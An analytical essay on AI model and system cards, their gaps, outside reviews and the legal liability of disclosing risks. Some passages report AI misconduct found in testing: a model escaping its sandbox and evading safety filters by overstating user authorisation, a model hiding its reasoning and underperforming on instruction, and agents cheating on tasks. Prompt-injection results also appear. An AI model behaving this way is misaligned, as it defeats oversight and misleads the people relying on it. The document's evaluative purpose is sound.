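Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card, and they had reasons to want it to succeed. Margaret Mitchell, one of the five, is the first author of the original model card proposal, and Camille François is the founding president of ROOST. Still, they expect OpenAI to investigate what causes the racial gap and show that it can reduce the gap. They also object to the US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. A platform in Brazil or India would struggle to apply the breakdown to its own users. François and colleagues had asked in April for results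 by skin tone and region.

No one can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is worse than its competitors', because the other developers don't publish cards. This is awkward for OpenAI, which is the only company with a published racial gap, though rival products may have larger ones. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools. For now, most outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

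### When vagueness is justified

The classifier had advantages that a general-purpose chatbot lacks. It does one thing, its failures are easy to define, and NCMEC could supply confirmed examples. A chatbot has too many uses to list, and a very long card would have drawbacks too. Research on compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, finds that they often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this research but reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. Their reply is only partly convincing, since model cards were originally proposed for affected members of the public as well.

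These arguments support a short card, but a short card can still be specific. The contract company could write in one sentence that it tested English-language commercial contracts and has no results for wills or for other languages. A probate lawyer who read that would know to look elsewhere or run a trial first. A developer that can't test every use can still describe where its testing stopped. If it has run dozens of tests, the number of possible uses doesn't justify writing only "may produce inaccurate output".

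Developers have better reason to keep some details secret, such as the prompts that defeat a biology safeguard. François and colleagues reply that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that security specialists prefer several layers of protection to concealment. That is an argument against relying on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that developers should publish everything. Even the classifier's results could, in principle, help an offender learn which images are more likely to get through. The case for publishing them is that every platform using the classifier needs the same information to guard against what it misses.

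The case for withholding a detail depends on whether it would help attackers more than defenders. The exact wording of a successful attack usually would, but the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the general type of attack usually wouldn't. A developer acting in good faith can publish the last three, explain what it has withheld and show the rest to vetted reviewers. A developer that cites security is more likely to be evasive if it also withholds results that have no bearing on security, such as how often a summarizer omits a deadline.

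Sometimes the science isn't good enough to put a number on a risk, such as the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. In child safety, François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect results while its competitors publish nothing. They recommend that developers report the tests they have run, however imperfect, and the limits of their measurements. They also suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC hold the test images and run developers' models on them, so nobody else has to possess them.

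For Images 2.0, OpenAI could have reported how many pictures the bioweapons expert examined and how many were accurate enough to cause concern, without estimating how likely an attack was. The missing scores for the monitor are harder to defend. OpenAI called the monitor's recall and precision "comparable" to those of the text systems, so it must have measured them, and the limits of the science can't explain why it left them out. Security concerns might explain it, although an overall recall rate wouldn't show anyone which images get past the monitor.

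## What frontier system cards report and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now publish a long safety document at or near the launch of each major model, with results from dozens of tests and some frank accounts of failures. These documents are too long for most people to finish, and each company mostly tests its own models using its own methods. Outside reviewers have agreed with many of the conclusions but have sometimes found the evidence weaker than it looked.

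### Late and missing cards in 2025

On March 25, 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Ten months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the company had committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published a card.

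Google then published a model card, which an AI governance expert criticized as meager and worrisome, according to Fortune. By the time Google updated the card on May 9, it had released a second version of the model and moved the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" from the March version to the May one. A developer who had saved the first card could easily have applied its results to the wrong model. In the updated card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google promised a fuller technical report, which it later published as *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

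OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It told Fortune that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", unlike its reasoning models such as o3. This is a fair argument for the most extreme dangers, since a model weaker than one already on sale is unlikely to give anyone a new way to build a weapon. It is less convincing for everyday failures, because a weaker model may invent facts or obey malicious instructions more often, and a company building on GPT-4.1 needed to know how often it did so.

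xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of August 20, about six weeks later, although an earlier version may have existed. Meta published a card for Llama 4 that spring, but safety experts criticized it too, and it was about as short as Google's.

Documentation improved after that. Google DeepMind wrote in its November *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than in previous cards. It also published a separate report on the model's most dangerous capabilities. xAI's documentation took longer to improve. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

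### Length and timing in late 2026

OpenAI now publishes its main system cards on launch day, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and for GPT-6.2 on November 17 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a detailed outside review of the model's system card appeared two days later.

Google was slightly slower with Gemini 4 Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners got the model on September 30. Google published its safety report in October and explained its approach publicly on October 13 in the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

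The three companies' documents from that autumn are all long:

| Developer and model | Date | Length | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | More than 200 pages | METR and others; Anthropic ran most tests itself |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | More than 70 pages | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | October | More than 90 pages | Independent tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |

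In July 2026, an online discussion compared documents of 319, 77 and 26 pages from different laboratories. The longest was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, and a LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, confirms its length. The 26 pages probably refer to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. If so, the comparison was unfair to Google, because that report covers only severe risks and Google had published a model card alongside it. The gap has also narrowed, because Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is about a third shorter than its card for Fable 5, and Google's report for Gemini 4 Argon is at least three times as long as its Gemini 3 Pro report, if that report is 26 pages long.

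Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at a normal speed. The average across all 22 documents is only about 21,600 words, presumably because the model cards are shorter. Even the LessWrong reviewer, who reads these documents regularly, reported skipping parts of the 319 pages.

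### What fills the pages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows where the length comes from:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment: whether the model acts against the wishes of its developer or users | 49 |
| General capabilities | 40 |
| Weapons, automated AI research and overall alignment risk | 31 |
| Model welfare: whether the model itself may have interests that matter | 27 |
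| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections | 18 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Misuse of agents, and attacks on them | 13 |

A school or clinic that wants to offer the model to the public will mostly need the 18 pages on harmful requests and related subjects, which is fewer pages than Anthropic devotes to the model's welfare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance. It has about one page on false statements, though they are among the failures ordinary users are most likely to meet, and 28 pages on monitorability. A model is monitorable if people can tell from its written reasoning what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organized around misuse and loss of control, according to its contents list.

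Safety frameworks explain much of this emphasis. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each company uses its system cards to show that it has followed its rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. Only Astra was rated "High" for AI self-improvement. These ratings determine which safeguards OpenAI must have in place, but they give a business buyer little help in deciding whether to let the model answer customers' emails.

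Google's *Frontier Safety* page describes its safety reports as the full results and its model cards as summaries of them. This is a sensible way to serve different readers, provided the summaries keep the figures their readers need.

Meta's equivalent of a system card for its Muse Spark model is a Safety & Preparedness Report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines this report and seven documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It assesses whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to a safeguard, and finally to the remaining risk. A candid, detailed document can still fail this test if the company doesn't explain how its results led to the decision to release the model.

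### Failures the developers reported

The Fable 5.1 card discloses several unflattering results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted customers, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The model was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox.

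When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). An agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task, so a company that deploys agents needs a rate per task. The card's summary doesn't give one or suggest any precautions. If the true rate were 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk, the model would do this in about one in twenty tasks of 500 completions. The real rate may be much lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit.

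Readers may also struggle to tell which product a result applies to. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in one place and "no safeguards" in another. A hospital with access to Mythos therefore can't be sure it will receive the version Anthropic tested.

OpenAI also reports a weakness in GPT-6 Astra in its system card. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning may receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI says that it saw evasion mostly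 when it had instructed the model to evade, and that other tests also showed better behavior.

Both companies correct their cards in public. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Nineteen days after launch, it revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected several charts two days after releasing Fable 5 because they had labeled Fable's results as Mythos's. A dated list of changes is good practice, and few cards on Hugging Face have one. But most reviewers and journalists read a card in the first few days, before such corrections appear.

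xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, includes some unflattering figures. On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.30. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, 0.33 of the attacks succeeded. A company that planned to let Grok 4.20 read incoming email could act on this straight away, by stopping the agent from sending anything without approval.

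That 33% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks and so failed in 0.21%, because the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI generated its attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and had used the same approach to train Astra to resist such attacks. For a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training. Results on those prompts are a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. Astra may well be far more resistant than Grok 4.20, but the two cards can't show by how much.

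Campsie and colleagues found the same difficulty throughout their collection. Laboratories often choose different tests. Even when they choose the same one, they may run different versions, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. Many models now score close to the maximum on older tests, so the remaining differences mean little. New tests solve that problem but make it harder to compare a model with last year's.

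### Completeness scores

Several groups have tried to make documentation comparable by scoring it. *AI Transparency Atlas* scored 50 models out of 100 points, at a total cost of less than $3. The researchers' software searched the web for documentation on each item in a list, such as jailbreaks or training data. Three language models then rated the information as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote.

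xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. The largest losses were for deceptive behavior (148 points across all the models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points in total, so the models lost 74% of the available points for deception and 58% for child safety. This agrees with the evidence from Hugging Face that developers document safety less well than technical details.

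Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators and covers companies' conduct more broadly, including where they get their data and how people use their models after release. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. xAI scored 14, compared with about 80% in the Atlas. Both results could be accurate, because a company can report its safety test results while publishing almost nothing about its data, computing power or users. But a buyer who saw only one of the scores would be badly misled.

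Neither score measures whether a card is useful. In the Atlas, a card earns up to 2 points for token counts and only 1 for the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Jailbreaks and some other attacks count separately. A card earns no points for having an outsider run the tests.

The scores also don't measure how safe a model is or whether its card is accurate. A card earns the same points for a detailed account of jailbreak tests whether 1% or 50% of the attacks succeeded, which is reasonable for a measure of transparency as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of safety. The failure to check accuracy is more serious, because a scorer who reads only published documents would give full marks to an invented error rate. Someone would have to test the model or see the company's evidence to catch it.

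### Reviews of the developers' judgments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got to see some of Anthropic's evidence. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", and referred readers to a longer Risk Report for the reasons. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the claim that the risk was low as of July.

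METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

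The reason for a low rating matters to anyone who relies on it. Safeguards that make one model safe may also work for a stronger model, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, every more capable model needs a new assessment. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, which it described as an upgrade, 20 days after METR's review.

Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who reviews most major system cards at length from the published text. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk was still low. He also agreed that the new model fell short of the company's second biology threshold, which concerns the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons. But he argued that such decisions rest on "vibes", because Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have crossed the threshold.

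In the biology tests, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The longer estimate suggests a growing danger, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the model is still well short of the threshold. A reader can't check the decision without knowing in advance whether, say, a 5 for feasibility would have counted as crossing the threshold.

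Mowshowitz rejected a third decision, that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a doubling of speed is enough, but stating the threshold as a number would at least have made clear what the disagreement was about.

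In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Security teams need to know the difference. If attackers can exploit known flaws faster, the priority is to install updates sooner, but if they can find unknown flaws more easily, companies also need to search their own code.

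### Independent tests of the models

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model, including a variant without the filters that normally screen biological content. With the filters off, the model's own training should still have led it to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant rarely refused when tested with requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

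Every version with the full production safeguards had refused the requests, so the flaw would have mattered only if the filters had failed. The case still shows how early access and several configurations can help outside testers. SecureBio found the weakness within days, while OpenAI could still fix it. If SecureBio had received only the finished product, the filters would have hidden the problem.

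In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on tasks. It ran the models through the same 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The system cards show that the leading companies look for such behavior. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has sections on impossible tasks and on reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the job properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on "blocker deception", and Google has one on cheating in its report for Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the two in the table. But each company designs its own tests, so readers could not have learned from the cards that one model cheats almost 80 times as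 often as another.

Gray Swan's figures have limits too. They apply only to its own scenarios, and ordinary office work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The company also sells AI security services and has run tests with OpenAI, whose model came first. This is a reason to want another group to repeat the comparison, though it isn't evidence of bias.

The model Gray Swan tested from Flash, Google's faster, cheaper line, cheated nearly eight times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This weakens OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, because a model can be too weak to raise the most extreme risks and still be the one most likely to deceive a customer about whether it has finished a job. Cheap models also tend to handle large volumes of routine work, so their everyday failure rates deserve as much attention as those of flagship models.

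### The case for the laboratories

Defenders of these system cards can point out that few industries volunteer so much about their products' faults. Car makers and drug companies disclose a lot, but largely because regulators require it. It is hard to think of another company that would announce on launch day that its new product is less honest under pressure than the last one. The critics also depend on this openness. Epoch based its review on public evidence, Mowshowitz quotes the cards at length, and METR and SecureBio could do their work only because the companies gave them access.

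This is a good reply to anyone who accuses Anthropic or OpenAI of simply hiding risks. It is less convincing as evidence that the cards help readers decide what to do, because a long and honest document can still leave out the failure rate that a buyer needs. Some of the disclosure is also no longer voluntary. Anthropic describes a compliance framework for its obligations under a California law and a European code of practice. Mowshowitz, reviewing OpenAI's latest card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), said that a lot of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong", and skipped most of it.

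Depending on the companies also limits what critics can find. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that other readers never saw, so people who had only the public version may have been too confident in it. Companies that share more also expose themselves to more criticism, because journalists and rivals can quote Anthropic's admission about honesty but not a test that a competitor never ran or published.

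## Whether writing down a risk increases legal liability

A developer that publishes a weakness in its model also gives evidence to anyone who later sues over it. Fear of lawsuits is therefore an obvious explanation for model cards that omit risks. The explanation has four premises:

1. A written risk is evidence that the developer knew of the danger.
2. Proof of knowledge makes courts more likely to award damages, and makes the awards larger.
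3. Developers and their lawyers foresee this.
4. Developers therefore investigate or disclose less than they otherwise would.

Ramakrishnan (2026) makes the strongest version of the argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies with dangerous products often have reasons not to test them and, once they find a danger, not to investigate it further or disclose it. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks market pressure alone explains a lot of this, because bad news about a product damages the company's reputation. Lawsuits add to the pressure. A company can cite its investigation in court as proof of care, but the same records can help a plaintiff show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew it might.

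The problem may be worse in AI than in other industries. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods answer to regulators who can demand tests or order recalls, which makes it harder for those companies to stay ignorant of risks. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulation of AI development. Society also depends on AI developers to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise.

### Written risks as evidence of knowledge

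The most general claim an injured person can bring in a US court is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Failure to warn is a more specific claim, that a maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not give adequate warning. Evidence of what the company knew helps with both claims, and plaintiffs can get it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A jury could see a test log, an engineer's email or a paragraph cut from a draft model card.

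*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the Ford Pinto case, Grimshaw v. Ford, as an example of a company that lost in court after discussing a risk in writing. According to MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Ford had decided against an $11 change to each car although it expected the change to prevent almost 200 burn deaths.

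But the premise applies to any record, including internal ones like Ford's. Leaving a known failure out of a model card doesn't remove it from the test logs. If plaintiffs find the logs, the omission makes the developer's position worse, because they can show that it knew about the failure and didn't warn anyone. A developer that published the failure can at least argue that it gave a warning. Fear of liability is therefore a better reason not to run a test than to hide the result.

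Not running the test is also risky. Under a "should have known" standard, ignorance is no defense if a careful developer would have looked. Ignorance gives better protection against punitive damages, which usually depend on what the company actually knew.

A published warning has limits as a defense. A jury might not accept that a line on page 140 of a system card adequately warned a teenager using a chatbot. But a developer that left the line out can't easily argue that nobody would have read it. Ramakrishnan describes a "heeding presumption" that lets plaintiffs in some courts reach a jury with fairly weak evidence that they would have followed a warning.

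Records can also help to prove which model caused an injury. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may record the attacker's requests. But if anyone can download the model, the hospital may never be able to prove that the attacker used it. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release, although a developer that did so without good reason would be more likely to lose on whether it took reasonable care. For developers of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the difficulty of tracing harm may offer more protection than leaving information off their model cards.

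### Whether proof of knowledge raises awards

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant. Most states require proof that the defendant was malicious or reckless or meant to cause harm, not just careless, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*. A common way to prove recklessness is to show that the company knew of a substantial risk and consciously disregarded it. According to Ramakrishnan, evidence of bad conduct can also lead juries to award more compensation for pain and suffering.

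The law therefore supports the second premise. It is harder to say how much difference the evidence makes to a real jury.

Viscusi suspected that juries were punishing companies for having done risk analysis at all, and tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Two verdicts against car makers had prompted the study. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. Another jury had ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over a minivan's door latch, after the company had calculated that a better latch would cost $0.50 per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

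In Viscusi's study, each participant read about a car accident and a company that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first done one of several types of risk analysis. If a sound analysis shows that an improvement would cost more than the harm it would prevent, the company wasn't negligent by the usual economic test, so it shouldn't pay punitive damages. Viscusi found that even sound analyses did not make punitive damages less likely. An abstract of the working paper reports that sound analyses made punitive damages more frequent. Participants imposed larger penalties on companies that put a higher value on human life in their calculations, apparently because they used that value as a starting point for the award.

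Viscusi's study is more useful as evidence about internal memos than about model cards. It varied the company's reasons for refusing to spend money, and did not test what happens when a company warns its customers. A developer that publishes "the model missed a deadline in 8% of long contracts" has recorded a risk, but has not recorded a decision that protecting the victims wasn't worth the cost of a fix.

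MacCoun accepted the result for the sake of argument but questioned the explanation. Viscusi had attributed it to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. Since every participant knew that the accident had happened, the experiment couldn't show that hindsight caused the difference. MacCoun suggested that jurors may object to weighing lives against money. If so, a memo about the cost of a fix is riskier for a developer than a table of error rates. In a follow-up in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

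Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) describes another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline also knew of a defect but declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door when the expected cost of an accident was $1,500. About 84% of participants awarded punitive damages. The figure was 74% to 78% when the accident destroyed only property and 95% to 96% when people died. Of about 90 judges who read the same scenarios, roughly 30% awarded punitive damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi writes that the gap suggests judges make fewer mistakes about risk. Feigenson replies that when almost a third of judges also ignore the economic test of comparing these two costs, the test may not be the right standard.

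Real juries award punitive damages far less often than the participants did. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties in which plaintiffs received punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases they won between 1988 and 1990. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) reports that there were about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998. Just over 7% of these, fewer than two a year, were in product cases.

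Vidmar also criticizes the wider research program that included Viscusi's experiments. Exxon, which was fighting a punitive damages award, had largely paid for the research. The mock trials in several experiments were short and one-sided. One, by other researchers in the program, was thirteen sentences long, and only two of those sentences gave the defendant's side.

These objections are good reasons to ignore the 84%, but they don't refute the premise. The 8.6% average includes cases where nobody could prove that the company knew anything, and the rate was probably much higher where plaintiffs had a damning memo. Real verdicts also provide some support. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that punitive awards are more likely and larger in states that require less evidence for them, while legal caps make awards smaller but not rarer. Evidence clearly matters,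 but nobody has measured how much a line in a model card would change a verdict.

### When disclosure pays

An example with invented figures shows how these incentives might work. A company sells a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, and the model sometimes misses one. If this injures a patient, the company will have to pay $10 million in compensation. It may also have to pay $50 million in punitive damages. (That is five times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should almost never exceed ten times, according to Center for Justice & Democracy.)

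The expected cost is the chance of harm multiplied by the average payment when harm occurs. For example, if the company stays silent, the expected cost is 4% × ($10 million + 10% × $50 million), or $0.6 million.

| Choice | Chance of harm | Chance of punitive damages after harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 4% | 10% | $0.6 million |
| Disclose without a fix | 3% | 60% | $1.2 million |
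| Disclose with a fix | 1% | 10% | $0.15 million, plus the fix |

Disclosing the risk without fixing it prevents some injuries, because a few pharmacists read the warning and check prescriptions themselves. But it doubles the company's expected cost, because a jury can now see that the company knew about the problem and sold the model anyway. Disclosing the risk and fixing it is much cheaper than staying silent, as long as the fix costs less than $0.45 million. One possible fix is to compare every prescription against a standard list of dangerous combinations.

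The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, for which there is no good data. If disclosing the risk raised the chance of punitive damages, but kept it below 20%, disclosure would be cheaper than silence even if the risk were never fixed.

The figures for silence also assume that plaintiffs find no evidence that the company knew. Suppose the company has already tested the model and recorded the missed combinations. If plaintiffs were certain to find that record, and it had the same effect on a jury as a published warning, silence would cost 4% × ($10 million + 60% × $50 million), or $1.6 million, compared with $1.2 million for disclosure. On these figures, disclosure costs less whenever the chance of plaintiffs finding the record is above 60%.

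The incentive is different before the company runs the test, because it doesn't yet know whether it will find something it can fix. If a fix would cost $0.1 million, the company's total cost is $0.25 million if it finds a problem it can fix and $1.2 million if it finds one it can't. Staying ignorant costs $0.6 million, so testing makes financial sense only if the chance of a fixable problem is above about 63%. Ramakrishnan's argument is most worrying here, because the failures that developers can't fix are often the ones that users most need to know about.

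If the company fixed the problem without telling anyone and the fix worked equally well, the chance of harm would fall from 4% to about 1.3%, and the expected cost would fall to $0.2 million. Most of the saving therefore comes from the fix, but disclosure saves about $50,000 more, so a company that can fix a risk cheaply has no legal reason to hide it.

Many weaknesses in language models have no complete fix, but a partial remedy may be easy. Developers can make a model invent fewer facts, for example, but can't stop it entirely. The contract company could tell customers to split long documents into parts, which sharply reduced the errors in the earlier example. A jury has more reason to think the developer was careful if the warning includes such advice than if it only admits the problem.

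### Documentation as a defense

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that keeping thorough records lowers a developer's exposure to liability. They draw on Decker and Rauhut's research into the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. It can also make insurance and loans easier to get.

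Courts judge a company's care partly by industry standards, including voluntary ones. Kierans and colleagues therefore expect the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to carry weight in lawsuits. Among other actions, the framework suggests having a plan for halting the development or use of a system that poses unacceptable risks. A developer that has such a plan, and records showing that it followed it, can present both to a jury as evidence of care.

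Following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability. In a 1932 case, a court held that the owner of a tugboat had been careless in not carrying a working radio receiver, although few other tugboats had one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a $20,000 test and then caused a $10 million injury could not defend itself by saying that its competitors skipped the test too. A developer that avoids testing so that it won't know about a risk may therefore still be liable.

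The nuclear evidence may not apply fully to AI. US law caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents, so they risk less by writing a damaging document than an AI developer with no cap does. Decker and Rauhut also studied records of good management, which are different from an admission that a product has an unsolved problem. Evidence that a company knew about a danger will probably help it with a jury if it dealt with the danger, and hurt it if it did nothing. Both sides can be right because they have different kinds of documents in mind.

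The defenses that AI companies have used offer better support for Kierans and colleagues. Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits over a model's dangerous behavior in which the developer claimed that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to argue convincingly without records of testing. Ramakrishnan also notes that negligence law gives a company's own lawyers an argument for better testing, because careful practice offers some protection if something goes wrong.

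### How both sides used safety documents in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. Their 16-year-old son, who had used ChatGPT, had died by suicide that April. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed that autumn, contains seven claims. Two are for failure to warn, one based on negligence and the other on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

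The lawyers rely partly on the system card OpenAI published on August 7, 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. They say the card contains two results for GPT-4o, the model the son had used. GPT-4o scored 100% in a category covering instructions for self-harm when testers sent a single harmful prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges, which means it failed in more than a quarter of those cases.

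Based on these results, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations, and that this testing hid the danger. The lawyers also quote a blog post published the day the family sued, in which OpenAI said it had learned over time that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. They treat this as an admission that OpenAI had known about the problem.

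The two scores and the blog post are OpenAI's own statements, as the lawyers report them. Neither document proves the allegation that OpenAI hid the danger. Both appeared months after the death, so they don't show what OpenAI knew while the son was using ChatGPT. The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI discovered the weakness before releasing GPT-4o or in the months that followed. Dated test records could settle the question, and the family can ask for them in discovery. The two tests may also have differed in more than conversation length. If the longer test used harder requests, length would explain only part of the drop.

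OpenAI also cited its published results in its answer of November 25, 2025, which Ramakrishnan quotes. The company said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard" it publishes. The family is therefore using OpenAI's safety documents as evidence of concealment, while OpenAI is using them as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan's article, which cites work from as late as July 2026, still describes the family's account of the testing as an allegation.

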